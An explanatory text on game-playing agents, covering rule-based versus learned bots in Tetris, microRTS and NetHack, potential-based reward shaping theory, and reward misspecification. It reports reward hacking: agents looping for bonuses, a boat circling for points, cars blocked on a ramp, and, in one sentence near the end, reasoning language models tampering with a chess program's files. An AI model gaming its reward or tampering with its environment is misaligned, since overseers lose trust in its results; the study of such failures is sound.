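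The learning algorithm still mattered. Szita and Lőrincz had already used the cross-entropy method in 2006 to clear about 350,000 lines. Algorta and Şimşek list Dellacherie's features for that run, but Szita and Lőrincz's own paper describes the older column heights, height differences and holes. If they used the older features, choosing the weights better raised scores about fiftyfold. Either way, Thiery and Scherrer raised scores another hundredfold by applying the same method to better features. These ratios are rough because small changes to the game change scores greatly. For example, one controller from 2005 cleared 480 million lines, but it could see the next piece as well as the current one.

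People supplied the features in all of these programs. As late as 2019, networks trained on the raw squares of the grid had cleared at most a couple of hundred lines.

### Scripted strategy bots and the agent that beat them

In a real-time strategy game, players gather resources, construct buildings, train units and fight without taking turns. Scripted bots dominated the annual competitions for one such game, *StarCraft: Brood War*. At the AIIDE Starcraft AI Competition, a bot called Locutus came first in 2019 with 90% of its games won (*AIIDE2019 StarcraftAICompetition*), and in 2023 BananaBrain won 84.5% and Stardust 83.4% (*AIIDE 2023*). Firstpost's *Facebook's first AI bot for 'StarCraft* reports that the company's first entry lost to bots by hobbyist coders. This loss doesn't necessarily show that scripted rules beat learning, because a research laboratory's bot need not be a learned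 one.

StarCraft bots take an enormous amount of engineering. *The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues, 2018) describes microRTS, a much smaller game meant to let researchers concentrate on the underlying problems. It has workers, three types of fighting unit and two types of building on a square grid. In the competition's main track, both players see the whole map, nothing is random, and every bot can use a simulator to look ahead. Scripts did well there too. *microPhantom* (2020) criticizes such contests for encouraging rival bots to be hard-coded to win instead of trying new techniques.

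*Gym-μRTS* (2021) describes an early learned agent that won 91% of its games against a pool of bots, on a single map, after 63 hours of training. Most of its losses were to a bot called Droplet, which usually destroyed the agent's first barracks. Other bots rarely did this, so the agent had little experience of it and kept rebuilding the barracks until it ran out of resources.

In 2023, RAISocketAI became the first trained agent to win the competition. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes its training. Self-play alone produced an agent that beat CoacAI, the hand-written 2020 winner, in only 20% of games. Goodfriend then used CoacAI and Mayari, the hand-written 2021 winner, as opponents in half of the training games, and the agent's win rate rose to about 90% against each. Goodfriend used a shaped reward at first, then shifted it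 towards rewarding only wins. Goodfriend also trained separate networks for particular maps, which raised the win rate on one of them from below 10% to above 90%. The finished agent contained seven networks and a hand-written rule for choosing among them.

RAISocketAI won 72% of its games in the competition, the highest rate of the 11 submissions. Two of the organisers' reference bots, which were ineligible for the title, had higher win rates. Mayari won 82% of its games, and 2L, a program produced by an automatic search, won 76%. RAISocketAI beat both of them head to head but lost more games to weaker opponents.

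| Opponent | RAISocketAI's wins, all eight maps | RAISocketAI's wins, largest map |
|---|---|---|
| Mayari | 65% | 0% |
| 2L | 60% | 0% |
| ObiBotKenobi (second place) | 51% | 28% |
| LightRush (simple script) | 68% | 0% |
| WorkerRush (simple script) | 79% | 70% |

Some of RAISocketAI's losses probably had nothing to do with strategy. Agents had a tenth of a second per move. In a few batches, RAISocketAI lost almost every game on maps where it otherwise won almost every game, which suggests that the competition's computers were running slowly. Without those batches, its average rises to 84%.

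The failure on the largest map was real, however. Attacking as early as possible works well on the smaller maps, but building up an army first seems to work better on the largest, and the agent never learned to do that. Goodfriend later trained a network to copy Mayari's moves, and on the largest map it beat Mayari in 40% of games and CoacAI in 20%. Further training with a reward for winning improved the network on most maps but almost eliminated those wins.

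Training RAISocketAI took 70 GPU-days, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 70 days. That is a lot for a mostly academic contest, but far less than DeepMind's AlphaStar used to reach grandmaster level in StarCraft II, which took 44 days on thousands of processors. Rule-based agents kept winning elsewhere on small budgets. Goodfriend counts four similar strategy contests on the competition site Kaggle since 2020, and rule-based agents won three of them.

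After the 2023 result, programs could still beat RAISocketAI in microRTS. *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces* (Moraes and Lelis, 2024) used an automatic search to write a program for each of six maps. These programs scored 83% against RAISocketAI on average, and 100% on the largest map. RAISocketAI had trained on only two of the six maps, so the average partly measures how well it coped with unfamiliar ones. On the smallest map, where RAISocketAI had a specially trained network, the programs scored only 41%. Moraes and Lelis attribute this to the network's skill at controlling individual units in combat, which their programming language could not express.

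A bot called TMA won the 2024 competition. However, *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) ranks RAISocketAI, not TMA, as the strongest opponent in its test pool on one mid-sized map. The researchers trained a standard learned agent partly against TMA. On that map, the agent beat TMA in all 100 test games but won only 1% of its decided games against RAISocketAI, which it had not faced in training.

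### AutoAscend and the NetHack Challenge

NetHack is a single-player game from 1987 that shows its dungeon as text characters. To win, the hero must go down through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and climb back out, which players call ascending. Every game has a new dungeon, death is permanent, and a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

Hobbyists had been writing NetHack bots for years, including TAEB, BotHack and SWAGGINZZZ. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) reports that such bots often got ahead by exploiting bugs or weaknesses that the developers have since removed. The organisers knew of no bot that had ascended (won the game) in the challenge's version of NetHack.

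The challenge ran for 144 days in 2021 and drew 483 registered entrants and 631 submissions. Entrants could train an agent, write one by hand or combine the two. Each final submission played 4,096 games with a range of characters, from strong Valkyries to weak Tourists. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions, then by median in-game score, then by mean score. No agent ascended, so median score decided the ranking.

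Rule-based entries took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of about 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the "neural" track. That entry, RAPH, was a hybrid. Hand-written rules handled exploring, eating and managing equipment, and also determined which skill to use. A trained network took over only when a hostile monster was near.

AutoAscend's code first works out the state of the game. The screen shows only the current level and the latest messages, so the program records every level it has visited, including items, shops, staircases and the age of corpses. It also uses indirect evidence, such as a shopkeeper's price, to infer what an unidentified item could be.

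The program then chooses a *strategy*, which is a routine for one purpose, such as exploring a level or solving a box-pushing puzzle. Strategies can interrupt each other. If a monster appears during exploration, the fighting strategy takes over, and if the hero is then badly hurt, emergency healing interrupts the fight. The programmers therefore don't have to write a separate plan for every combination of events.

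In a fight, the program scores 34 possible actions and carries out the best. The hero can move, strike, fire a missile or zap a wand in any of eight directions. The hero can also wait or write "Elbereth", a word that scares off many monsters. The scores use damage formulas from NetHack's source code and facts from its wiki. For instance, the program avoids striking a floating eye by hand, which would paralyse the hero.

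Three rules for eating made a large difference, especially for heroes who are poor fighters:

```
if a fresh, safe corpse is nearby and the hero isn't full:    eat it
else if the hero is hungry and carries rations:               eat them
else if the hero is fainting and hasn't prayed in 500 turns:  pray
```

The first rule works only because the program has recorded how old each corpse is. A learning agent would have to learn that old meat is dangerous from a penalty that comes well after the meal, and it would need memory to apply what it learned.

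### How entrants adapted to the median

A median doesn't depend on how far the best games go. If five games score 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 50,000, the median is 3,000, and it would be the same if the last game had stopped at 4,000. Once a game has passed the likely median, playing on uses evaluation time for almost no gain. An entrant does better by improving the games that go badly, which are mostly those with weak heroes.

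Several teams acted on this. Hambro and colleagues found signs that the second-placed rule-based entry and RAPH deliberately ended games after reaching a certain score. Quitting was the most common recorded ending for both, at 44% and 46% of games. RAPH and the third-placed neural entry also seem to have kept their heroes on the first level, where the monsters are weaker. Food is limited there, so staying probably contributed to the many deaths after fainting from hunger.

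None of this broke the rules, but the organisers had specified a high median score when they wanted progress towards ascension. The hand-coders exploited the difference, as a learning algorithm might have. Specification gaming therefore doesn't require learning, only a search for a high score, which a person can also carry out.

Hambro and colleagues describe the winning median score of 5,300 as only just above beginner level. Human games that end in ascension average about 7 million.

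### Copying the winner

AutoAscend could also generate unlimited expert games, so researchers could test whether a network could learn to play as its rules did. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, recorded about 110,000 AutoAscend games, containing more than 3 billion steps. They modified the bot to label every action with the strategy that had produced it, then trained networks to predict the action from the screen. Each network trained for 48 hours on a single graphics processor.

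| Policy | Median score from imitation | Median score with reinforcement learning added |
|---|---|---|
| Basic network with a memory | 403 | 779 |
| Same, with strategy labels | 614 | 972 |
| Larger network (a transformer) | 914 | 887 |
| Same, with strategy labels | 731 | 894 |
| AutoAscend itself | 4,918 | |

The strategy labels helped the basic network, which first predicted AutoAscend's current strategy and then used a separate output layer for that strategy. Making the output layer bigger without the labels did not help, so the benefit came from the structure rather than the extra capacity. The labels made the larger network worse when it learned by imitation alone. Piterbarg and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since that network already fitted the recorded games too closely. Reinforcement learning, which lets a network practise recovering from its own mistakes, helped the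 basic network most.

More data and larger networks did not bring scores close to AutoAscend's. As the number of training games rose from 10 to 100,000, the mean score levelled off at around 1,000, against about 8,500 for AutoAscend. Doubling the size of the larger network lowered its score. This is good evidence against relying on more games alone to improve networks like these, but weaker evidence about scale in general, because training was limited to only 48 hours on one processor.

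The networks also had less information than their teacher, AutoAscend. They received only the text on the screen, whereas AutoAscend could use richer data from the game and its own records of earlier levels. The same screen could therefore call for different actions depending on information the networks lacked, as it would for a DoorKey agent that could not observe whether it held the key. The networks' memory could in principle have supplied some of the missing information, but only if it retained the right details over tens of thousands of steps.

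AutoAscend's median score in the 2021 challenge was nearly three times that of neural entries according to Hambro and colleagues, and more than four times according to Piterbarg and colleagues. The figures probably differ because they compare AutoAscend with different entries. Hambro and colleagues use RAPH, the winner of the neural track. Piterbarg and colleagues exclude RAPH and the runner-up, KakaoBrain, because both relied on hand-made components, and treat the third-placed entry as the best fully learned one. A good part of the "neural" score in 2021 therefore came from rules.

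### The conditions that favoured rules

Long games made learning harder, most clearly in microRTS, where the same training methods succeeded on the smaller maps and failed on the largest. Games on the largest map lasted about 3,500 steps, compared with 925 on the next largest. A learning algorithm has to work out which of those thousands of actions led to the win, while a programmer who understands the game can just write a rule like "build an army first".

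Sparse rewards made NetHack even harder to learn, because an untrained agent will never win by accident. Entrants had to train their agents on something other than winning, such as the score. In Tetris, Dellacherie's advantage came from describing the board better, and sparse rewards can't explain it because a program earns a point for every line it clears.

NetHack also has an unusual amount of written knowledge, which makes hand-written rules much more attractive. Players have documented its monsters, items and tactics in great detail, and anyone can read the source code. AutoAscend's programmers could copy a damage formula into their bot, whereas Hambro and colleagues thought it unclear how to give a reinforcement learner the same information. Samuel had faced the opposite situation in checkers, where the best players could not put their knowledge into words.

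Small training budgets also helped hand-written rules, since a rule-based bot needs programming time but no training. More computing narrowed the gap in microRTS, where training for one map took less than 3 GPU-days in 2021 and training the winning agent took 70. It was not enough by itself in NetHack, where KakaoBrain trained each of its policies for 10 billion steps, using 16 GPUs, and still finished behind RAPH, which used a neural network only for fights.

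## When can an extra reward be added without changing the best policy?

An agent that never wins learns little from a reward for winning, so designers often reward progress as well. The agent may then learn to pursue these extra rewards instead of winning. To address this in microRTS, Goodfriend started with a shaped reward and then shifted it towards rewarding only wins. A theorem from 1999 shows that, for one kind of extra reward, this precaution is unnecessary in principle.

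### A corridor where finishing stops paying

Take a corridor of four cells:

```
A  B  C  G
```

The agent starts at A and moves one cell left or right at each step. Entering G ends the game and earns a reward of 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Walking straight to G takes three steps, so the return is 0.9² = 0.81. An agent that never reaches G earns 0.

Suppose the designer adds 0.5 for each step towards G and charges nothing for stepping back. Walking straight to G is then worth

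$$0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.81 \times 1.5 \approx 2.17$$

The agent could instead walk to C, step back to B, return to C, and carry on like this for ever. It collects 0.5 on every forward step, which adds up to

$$0.5 + \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.81} \approx 2.87$$

The best policy under the new reward never finishes the game. A similar bonus once led a simulated bicycle rider to ride in circles. The fix is to penalize the agent for stepping back, and the theorem gives the exact size of the penalty.

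### The theorem and its proof

A *potential* Φ assigns a number to every state. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the discounted change in that number:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F to the reward leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were. They also proved a converse: without further knowledge of the game, no other form of extra reward guarantees this. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is also harmless, but it gives the agent no guidance.)

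In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to G, so A, B, C and G have potentials −3, −2, −1 and 0.

| Step | One-sided bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.5 | 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 |
| B to C | 0.5 | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 |
| C to G | 0.5 | 0 + 1 = 1.0 |
| C back to B | 0 | 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8 |

Walking straight to G is worth 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.81, including the reward of 1 for entering G. Shuttling between B and C is worth 3.00, so the gap is 0.81, the same as under the true reward.

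To prove that this always works, add up the extra rewards along any path of T steps:

$$F(s_0,s_1) + \gamma\,F(s_1,s_2) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}F(s_{T-1},s_T) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state along the way is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the game goes on for ever and the potentials are bounded, the last term tends to 0 because it is multiplied by γᵀ. If the game ends in a state whose potential is 0, the last term is 0. The extra reward therefore totals −Φ(s₀) for every policy. In the corridor, every policy gains exactly 3 from the start, including the policy of shuttling for ever. The ranking of policies and the gaps between them stay the same, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. Klassen (2016) points this out in *Policy invariance under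 reward transformations*, and it matters because a learner rarely finds the exact optimum.

An agent can earn extra reward by going round a loop, although people sometimes describe the theorem as a guarantee that it can't. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the theory, corrects that description. For example, a trip from B to C and back earns 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38. But every policy collects a total of 2 in extra rewards from B onwards, so an agent that shuttles between B and C collects the same total over repeated trips.

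To prove the converse, we can try to recover a potential from a given bonus F by setting Φ(s) to minus the bonus for jumping from s straight to the end of the game. If this Φ reproduces F for every transition, F is potential-based. Otherwise, there are two states s and s′ for which going from s to the end through s′ earns a discounted bonus that differs by Δ from the bonus for going directly. Suppose a game offers both routes, and the true reward favours the one with the smaller bonus by Δ/2. The bonus then outweighs the difference in true reward and changes the best policy.

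Even in the corridor, a bonus for progress can change the best policy. Suppose we add a shortcut from B straight to G and, for simplicity, forbid stepping back. Under the original reward, the shortcut is better, worth 1 from B against 0.9 for the route through C. A bonus of 0.5 for every step towards G raises these values to 1.5 and 1.85, so the agent should now take the longer route. With the potential instead, the values are 3.0 and 2.9, so the shortcut is still better by 0.1.

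Bonuses that don't have the potential form can also be harmless. In the original corridor, any one-sided bonus below about 0.267 per step leaves walking straight to G as the best policy, but the designer has to know the corridor to work out that limit. St-Arnaud and colleagues' DoorKey bonus rewards approaching the next target and gives an equal penalty for moving away. This is close to the potential form but leaves out γ, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, though the bonus may well be harmless in that game.

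Some useful bonuses don't start out as potentials. Curiosity bonuses, for example, reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar situations and can change the best policy. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) devised a way to convert them into potential form. In DoorKey and a cliff-walking task, the conversion stopped the agent from settling on a worse policy and could also speed up training. Bahrpeyma explains that the guarantee holds only if the bonus at each step does not depend on what the agent does later.

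### A hand-written evaluation function as a teacher

A potential scores states by how promising they are, as an evaluation function does. Shannon's chess formula could serve as a potential if it were changed only for the end of the game. Used this way, it would guide learning during training instead of helping to choose each move.

*Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) compares two ways of helping a program that looks a fixed number of steps ahead. One adds an evaluation L to the positions where the search stops, as Shannon proposed. The other adds a potential-based reward at every step, with L as the potential. By the same cancellation as before, the two totals differ only by L at the starting position. That difference is the same for every line of play, so the planners in the paper choose the same moves with either method.

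The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. In the corridor, those values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for A, B and C. Using them as potentials gives every step towards G a total reward of 0, including the final step, where the 1 for winning cancels the loss of potential. Stepping back from C to B earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, so an agent that cares only about its next reward would play perfectly. A designer who knew the true values would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a guess at them.

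Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues guessed the value of each square in an open grid, where every step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random one otherwise. They estimated the value as minus the square's distance from the goal divided by 0.8, and also tried half that value. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential depended on how many it had already collected. These guesses are the same sort of judgement as the points for the key and the open door in the DoorKey score.

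Many learners keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives potential-based rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value. Given the same experience, the two learners update their Q-values by the same amounts.

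The first step in the corridor shows why. With a step size of 0.5, the shaped learner starts with an estimate of 0 for moving right from A. It receives 1.2, and its estimates in B are 0, so it raises the estimate to 0.6. The other learner starts at −3 for the same move, receives nothing, and reaches B, where its estimates are −2. Its new target is 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8, which is 1.2 higher than its old estimate, so it raises the estimate halfway, to −2.4. The two estimates still differ by exactly 3 and always will. Since the offset is the same for every action in a state, it doesn't change which action has the highest estimate. The learners therefore behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values, as nearly all the usual methods do.

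On this view, a potential acts as the learner's initial value estimates, which experience gradually corrects. A bad potential therefore can't permanently mislead a learner that keeps exploring, but it can greatly slow learning. Wiewiora warns that if the initial estimates are too low, a learner may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem before it first finds the goal. For tables, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial values directly instead of adding shaping rewards. A neural network has no table to fill in, so shaping is still useful there, but the exact equivalence no longer holds in general.

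### Endings, changing potentials and opponents

The proof requires the potential to be 0 where the game ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example where breaking this condition changes the best policy. From a state with potential 0, an agent can reach one ending that gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, or another that gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, these endings are worth 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the ending with no reward becomes the better choice whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to 0 wherever a particular game stops solves the problem. This includes games that stop because time has run out, even if the same state has a non-zero potential in the middle of another game. An earlier proposal, to leave out the extra reward on the last step, only moves the problem to the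 states just before the endings.

The rule can penalize the winning step. The hand-written score for the DoorKey maze was 2.9 just before the goal and 3.0 at the goal. Used as a potential, it must be 0 at the goal, so the winning step earns an extra −2.9, or −1.9 once the reward of 1 is included. Winning is still the best choice, because turning on the spot forever earns −0.29 a step, a discounted total of −2.9. But a learner whose estimates all start at 0 will lower its estimate of the winning move after its first win. Subtracting 3 from the score everywhere except the goal avoids this. The winning step then earns 1.1, and the ranking of policies is unchanged.

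Designers may also want to revise a potential during training, for instance because they estimate it from the agent's own experience or have a language model rewrite it. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the reward for leaving a state subtracts the potential that state had when the agent arrived. Suppose C has a potential of −1 when the agent enters it, and the designer raises it to −0.5 before the agent leaves. The reward for leaving must still subtract −1, because the reward for arriving used −1. The terms then cancel as before. Devlin and Kudenko also ran agents with random potentials that never settled, to demonstrate that the guarantee held. Revising potentials does break the equivalence with initial values, since nobody can set a table in advance to reflect later revisions.

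This timing is easy to get wrong in the many modern systems that store past steps and train on them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma points out that the cancellation breaks if the potential of a stored step's arrival state is updated but that of its departure state is not. Recomputing both with the current potential restores the form that leaves the best policy unchanged, although the learner's reward then changes slightly each time the potential is revised.

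In a game with several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so the natural goal is to preserve the set of *Nash equilibria*. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies where no player can do better by changing only their own. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) that potential-based rewards preserve this set, even if each player has a different potential, and that no other form of added reward does so in every game. This guarantee is limited because a game can have both good and bad equilibria, and Devlin and Kudenko note that shaping can change which one the learners reach.

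### Limited agents and the designer's true reward

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but this is only useful to an agent that can find that policy. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked which reward would lead a particular agent to the behaviour that scores highest on the designer's own reward. They later called this the optimal reward problem. The best reward for the agent may differ from the designer's own.

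In their first experiment, an agent foraged for worms in a three-by-three grid whose rows were dead-end corridors separated by walls. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the agent ate it, another appeared at the end of a different one. The designer's reward was 1 per worm. The agent could see the worm but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, and some positions were eight steps from the worm. An agent that planned fewer steps than that would often foresee no reward and move at random. The researchers added a second reward for actions the agent had not taken recently in its current position, then searched for the best balance between the two rewards at each planning depth.

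With no planning, both agents moved at random and the added reward made no difference. With eight or more steps of planning, the agent using only the true reward already behaved optimally. Between these extremes, the added reward helped a lot, and sometimes the agent did as well as one that used the true reward and planned two steps further. The added reward kept the agent moving systematically through the corridors until a worm came within range.

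The next experiment hid the worm until the agent was standing on it. An agent rewarded only for eating worms ate about one every 116,000 steps, far worse than random movement, which found one every 170 steps or so. With the best mixed reward, which gave nearly seven times as much weight to trying neglected actions as to eating, the agent ate one every 13 steps. A much more sophisticated agent, which remembered where it had already looked, ate one every 9 steps.

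A potential changes the total reward for a line of play only according to where the line starts and stops, so it can't favour one route over another of the same length between the same two points. In a 2011 paper, Sorg and colleagues compared potentials with unrestricted rewards in small mazes with pits. They used planners that estimated values from random samples, including a form of the Monte Carlo tree search that Go programs use. Unrestricted rewards beat potentials, and they produced near-optimal behaviour at every search depth tested. Potentials helped less as the search got deeper, because they could not correct errors made in the middle of a line.

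These results are consistent with Ng and colleagues' theorem, but they suggest that designers need not always follow it. The potential form is safe for any agent in any game, whereas the better rewards came from a search that repeatedly tested the agent against the true objective. Sorg and colleagues also tuned the worm rewards separately for each planning depth, so a reward tuned for a weak planner may not suit a stronger one.

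### Where the guarantee stops

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, so it doesn't correct mistakes in the original reward, such as a missing penalty. It also doesn't break ties, such as the one between "go to the goal" and "go to the corner" in DoorKey levels with a fixed goal.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee anything about how fast an agent learns. Bahrpeyma finds well-established results on which extra rewards are safe but only partial ones on which are helpful. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how large the gap between safe and helpful can be. They trained agents in two MiniGrid tasks on a nine-by-nine grid. In one, a wall with a single opening separated the agent from the goal. In the other, a line of lava replaced the wall, and stepping into it ended the game with a reward of 0. The agent saw only a seven-by-seven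 or five-by-five patch of squares in front of it and had no memory. It learned with PPO, a standard algorithm for training neural-network policies. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did 160 runs, ten for each combination of task, view and reward, and registered their main comparisons in advance.

They compared a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal with one based on distance along the shortest safe path. A third reward also used straight-line distance but, like the bonus in the corridor, gave points for moving closer and never deducted them for moving away. The table gives the results for the lava task. Early deaths are the share of games that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps.

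| Extra reward | Average success during training, 7×7 view | Same, 5×5 view | Early deaths, 7×7 view | Same, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 44% | 23% | 19% |
| Straight-line potential | 45% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| Shortest-path potential | 84% | 79% | 29% | 43% |
| One-sided bonus | 0% | not tested | 8% | not tested |

The shortest-path potential clearly helped, although with the larger view its advantage over no shaping was only just statistically significant. Without shaping, the agent soon learned to avoid the lava but often failed to find the opening. The shortest path runs through the opening, so this potential supplied the missing information, which came from a complete map that the agent never saw. The straight-line potential often points at the lava, and it had no detectable benefit over no shaping.

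It also more than doubled early deaths, and the rule about endings helps to explain how. If there were a pit beside cell B in the corridor, falling in would end the game, so the potential would rise from −2 to 0 and the agent would immediately earn 2. Stepping towards G would earn only 1.1. Continuing to G would still be better, since it is worth 2.9 from B, but the agent would have to learn about the later rewards before they affected its choices. Halfway to the goal in the lava task, a step into lava earned about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. The theorem applies to the policy at the end of successful learning and doesn't limit deaths along the way. The shortest-path potential has the same weakness, and with the smaller view it also more than doubled early deaths.

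All 20 runs with the one-sided bonus failed, ten on each task. Early deaths were rare, but the agents looped in almost every game. Moving to a neighbouring square and back takes six actions, including the turns, and repeating this forever is worth up to about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. The bonus used the same distance information as the straight-line potential, so these failures are good evidence that the form of the reward matters.

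On the easier task with a wall, shaping could help little, and with the smaller view it sometimes seriously impaired learning. Three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned to reach the goal, while all ten without shaping did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected that the cause was the small reward a negative potential gives for standing still. In the corridor, waiting at B would give 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 per step. These rewards can't make waiting optimal, because discounting limits their total to 2, the same total shaping reward that every policy gets from B. But PPO learns from individual steps and short stretches of play, and in the failed runs a game that timed out had a higher undiscounted total reward than one that reached the goal.

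They tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end of the game, which turned the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned. The network may have had trouble estimating values that depended on a map missing from its input, or the software's automatic rescaling of rewards may have interfered, but they tested neither possibility. The study covers only two small tasks and one algorithm with its default settings, so the failure rates may not carry over to other games.

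## What happens when the extra reward pays for the wrong thing?

A shaped reward is a *proxy*, meaning a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. For example, a designer who wants a soccer agent to score goals might also reward it for touching the ball, since an agent that never touches the ball never scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which is about models trained on human preferences, has a simple formula for a faulty reward of this kind:

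$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)\,s$$

Suppose the reward is αq + (1 − α)s, where q is what the designer wants, s is something else the reward happens to include, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Let q be the number of goals and s the number of touches, and set α to 0.9. An agent that wanders for 100 steps without finding the ball earns 0. An agent that dribbles upfield with ten touches and scores earns 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9. An agent that stands next to the ball and taps it 50 times earns 5, even though goals have nine times the weight of touches.

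Early in training, a reward for touching the ball works well because agents that reach the ball more often also score more often. But a learning algorithm keeps any change that raises the reward, and the reward doesn't indicate which part the designer cared about. Once the agent can control the ball well enough to tap it quickly, more training makes the agent worse at soccer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

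### A bicycle, a soccer player and a boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance and steer to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The rider circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

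In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues rebuilt this problem as a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom-right corner and a bonus for every move right or down. The agent got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it had found a loop that earned bonuses. When the researchers converted the same advice into potential-based form, the agent learned much faster than one with no advice. They also tried a one-sided bonus on a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and it did much less harm. The aim there is to keep going for as long as possible, so a loop can help.

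The soccer example above is also based on a real case, which Ng and colleagues used to motivate their theorem on shaping. In Parr's retelling in *Shaping* (2024), the designers added a reward for getting the ball, and the agent "vibrated" against it, touching it continually and never trying to score.

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not for progressing around it. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

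According to OpenAI, the boat's points were the game's ordinary score, and its mistake was to use that score as the objective. DeepMind (2020) instead describes the targets as a shaping reward, and people often group the boat with the other two cases. The distinction matters because potential-based shaping can't correct a mistake in the original reward, and under this one, circling the lagoon earned more reward than any normal way of completing the course.

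### More capable agents and worse results

Three stories don't show how common the problem is or when to expect it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied it more systematically in four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They defined a true reward for each task and nine faulty proxies in total. Some proxies had the right terms with the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. Others replaced one quantity with a similar one, or measured the right quantity in too small an area. The researchers trained agents with networks of different sizes on each proxy, then scored them on both the proxy and the true reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the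 smallest, depending on the task.

| Task | Proxies tested | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. The designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed, which seems nearly equivalent. Smaller networks learned to merge, slightly slowing the cars behind, while larger ones stopped the merging car on the ramp and left it there. Stopping the car can earn a higher reward. Suppose ten cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and one is waiting to join. If merging slows everyone to 25, the average speed is 25. If the eleventh car never moves, the average is 300/11, or about 27, even though that car never finishes its journey.

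The switch from merging to blocking was sudden, so it could not have been predicted from the good behaviour of smaller networks. Checking in advance that the proxy and the true reward agreed would not have been enough either, because in most of the tasks the two rewards were still positively correlated over the situations the agents met. Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted smaller network, but every detector did poorly on at least one of the five tasks.

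Riverraid, the only video game in the study, gave milder results. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks shot less but flew further and earned more points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything. (Some language models trained to reason have similarly tampered with a chess program's files instead of trying to win legally.) With the other proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth flying, larger networks did no harm, but long training eventually lowered the true reward.

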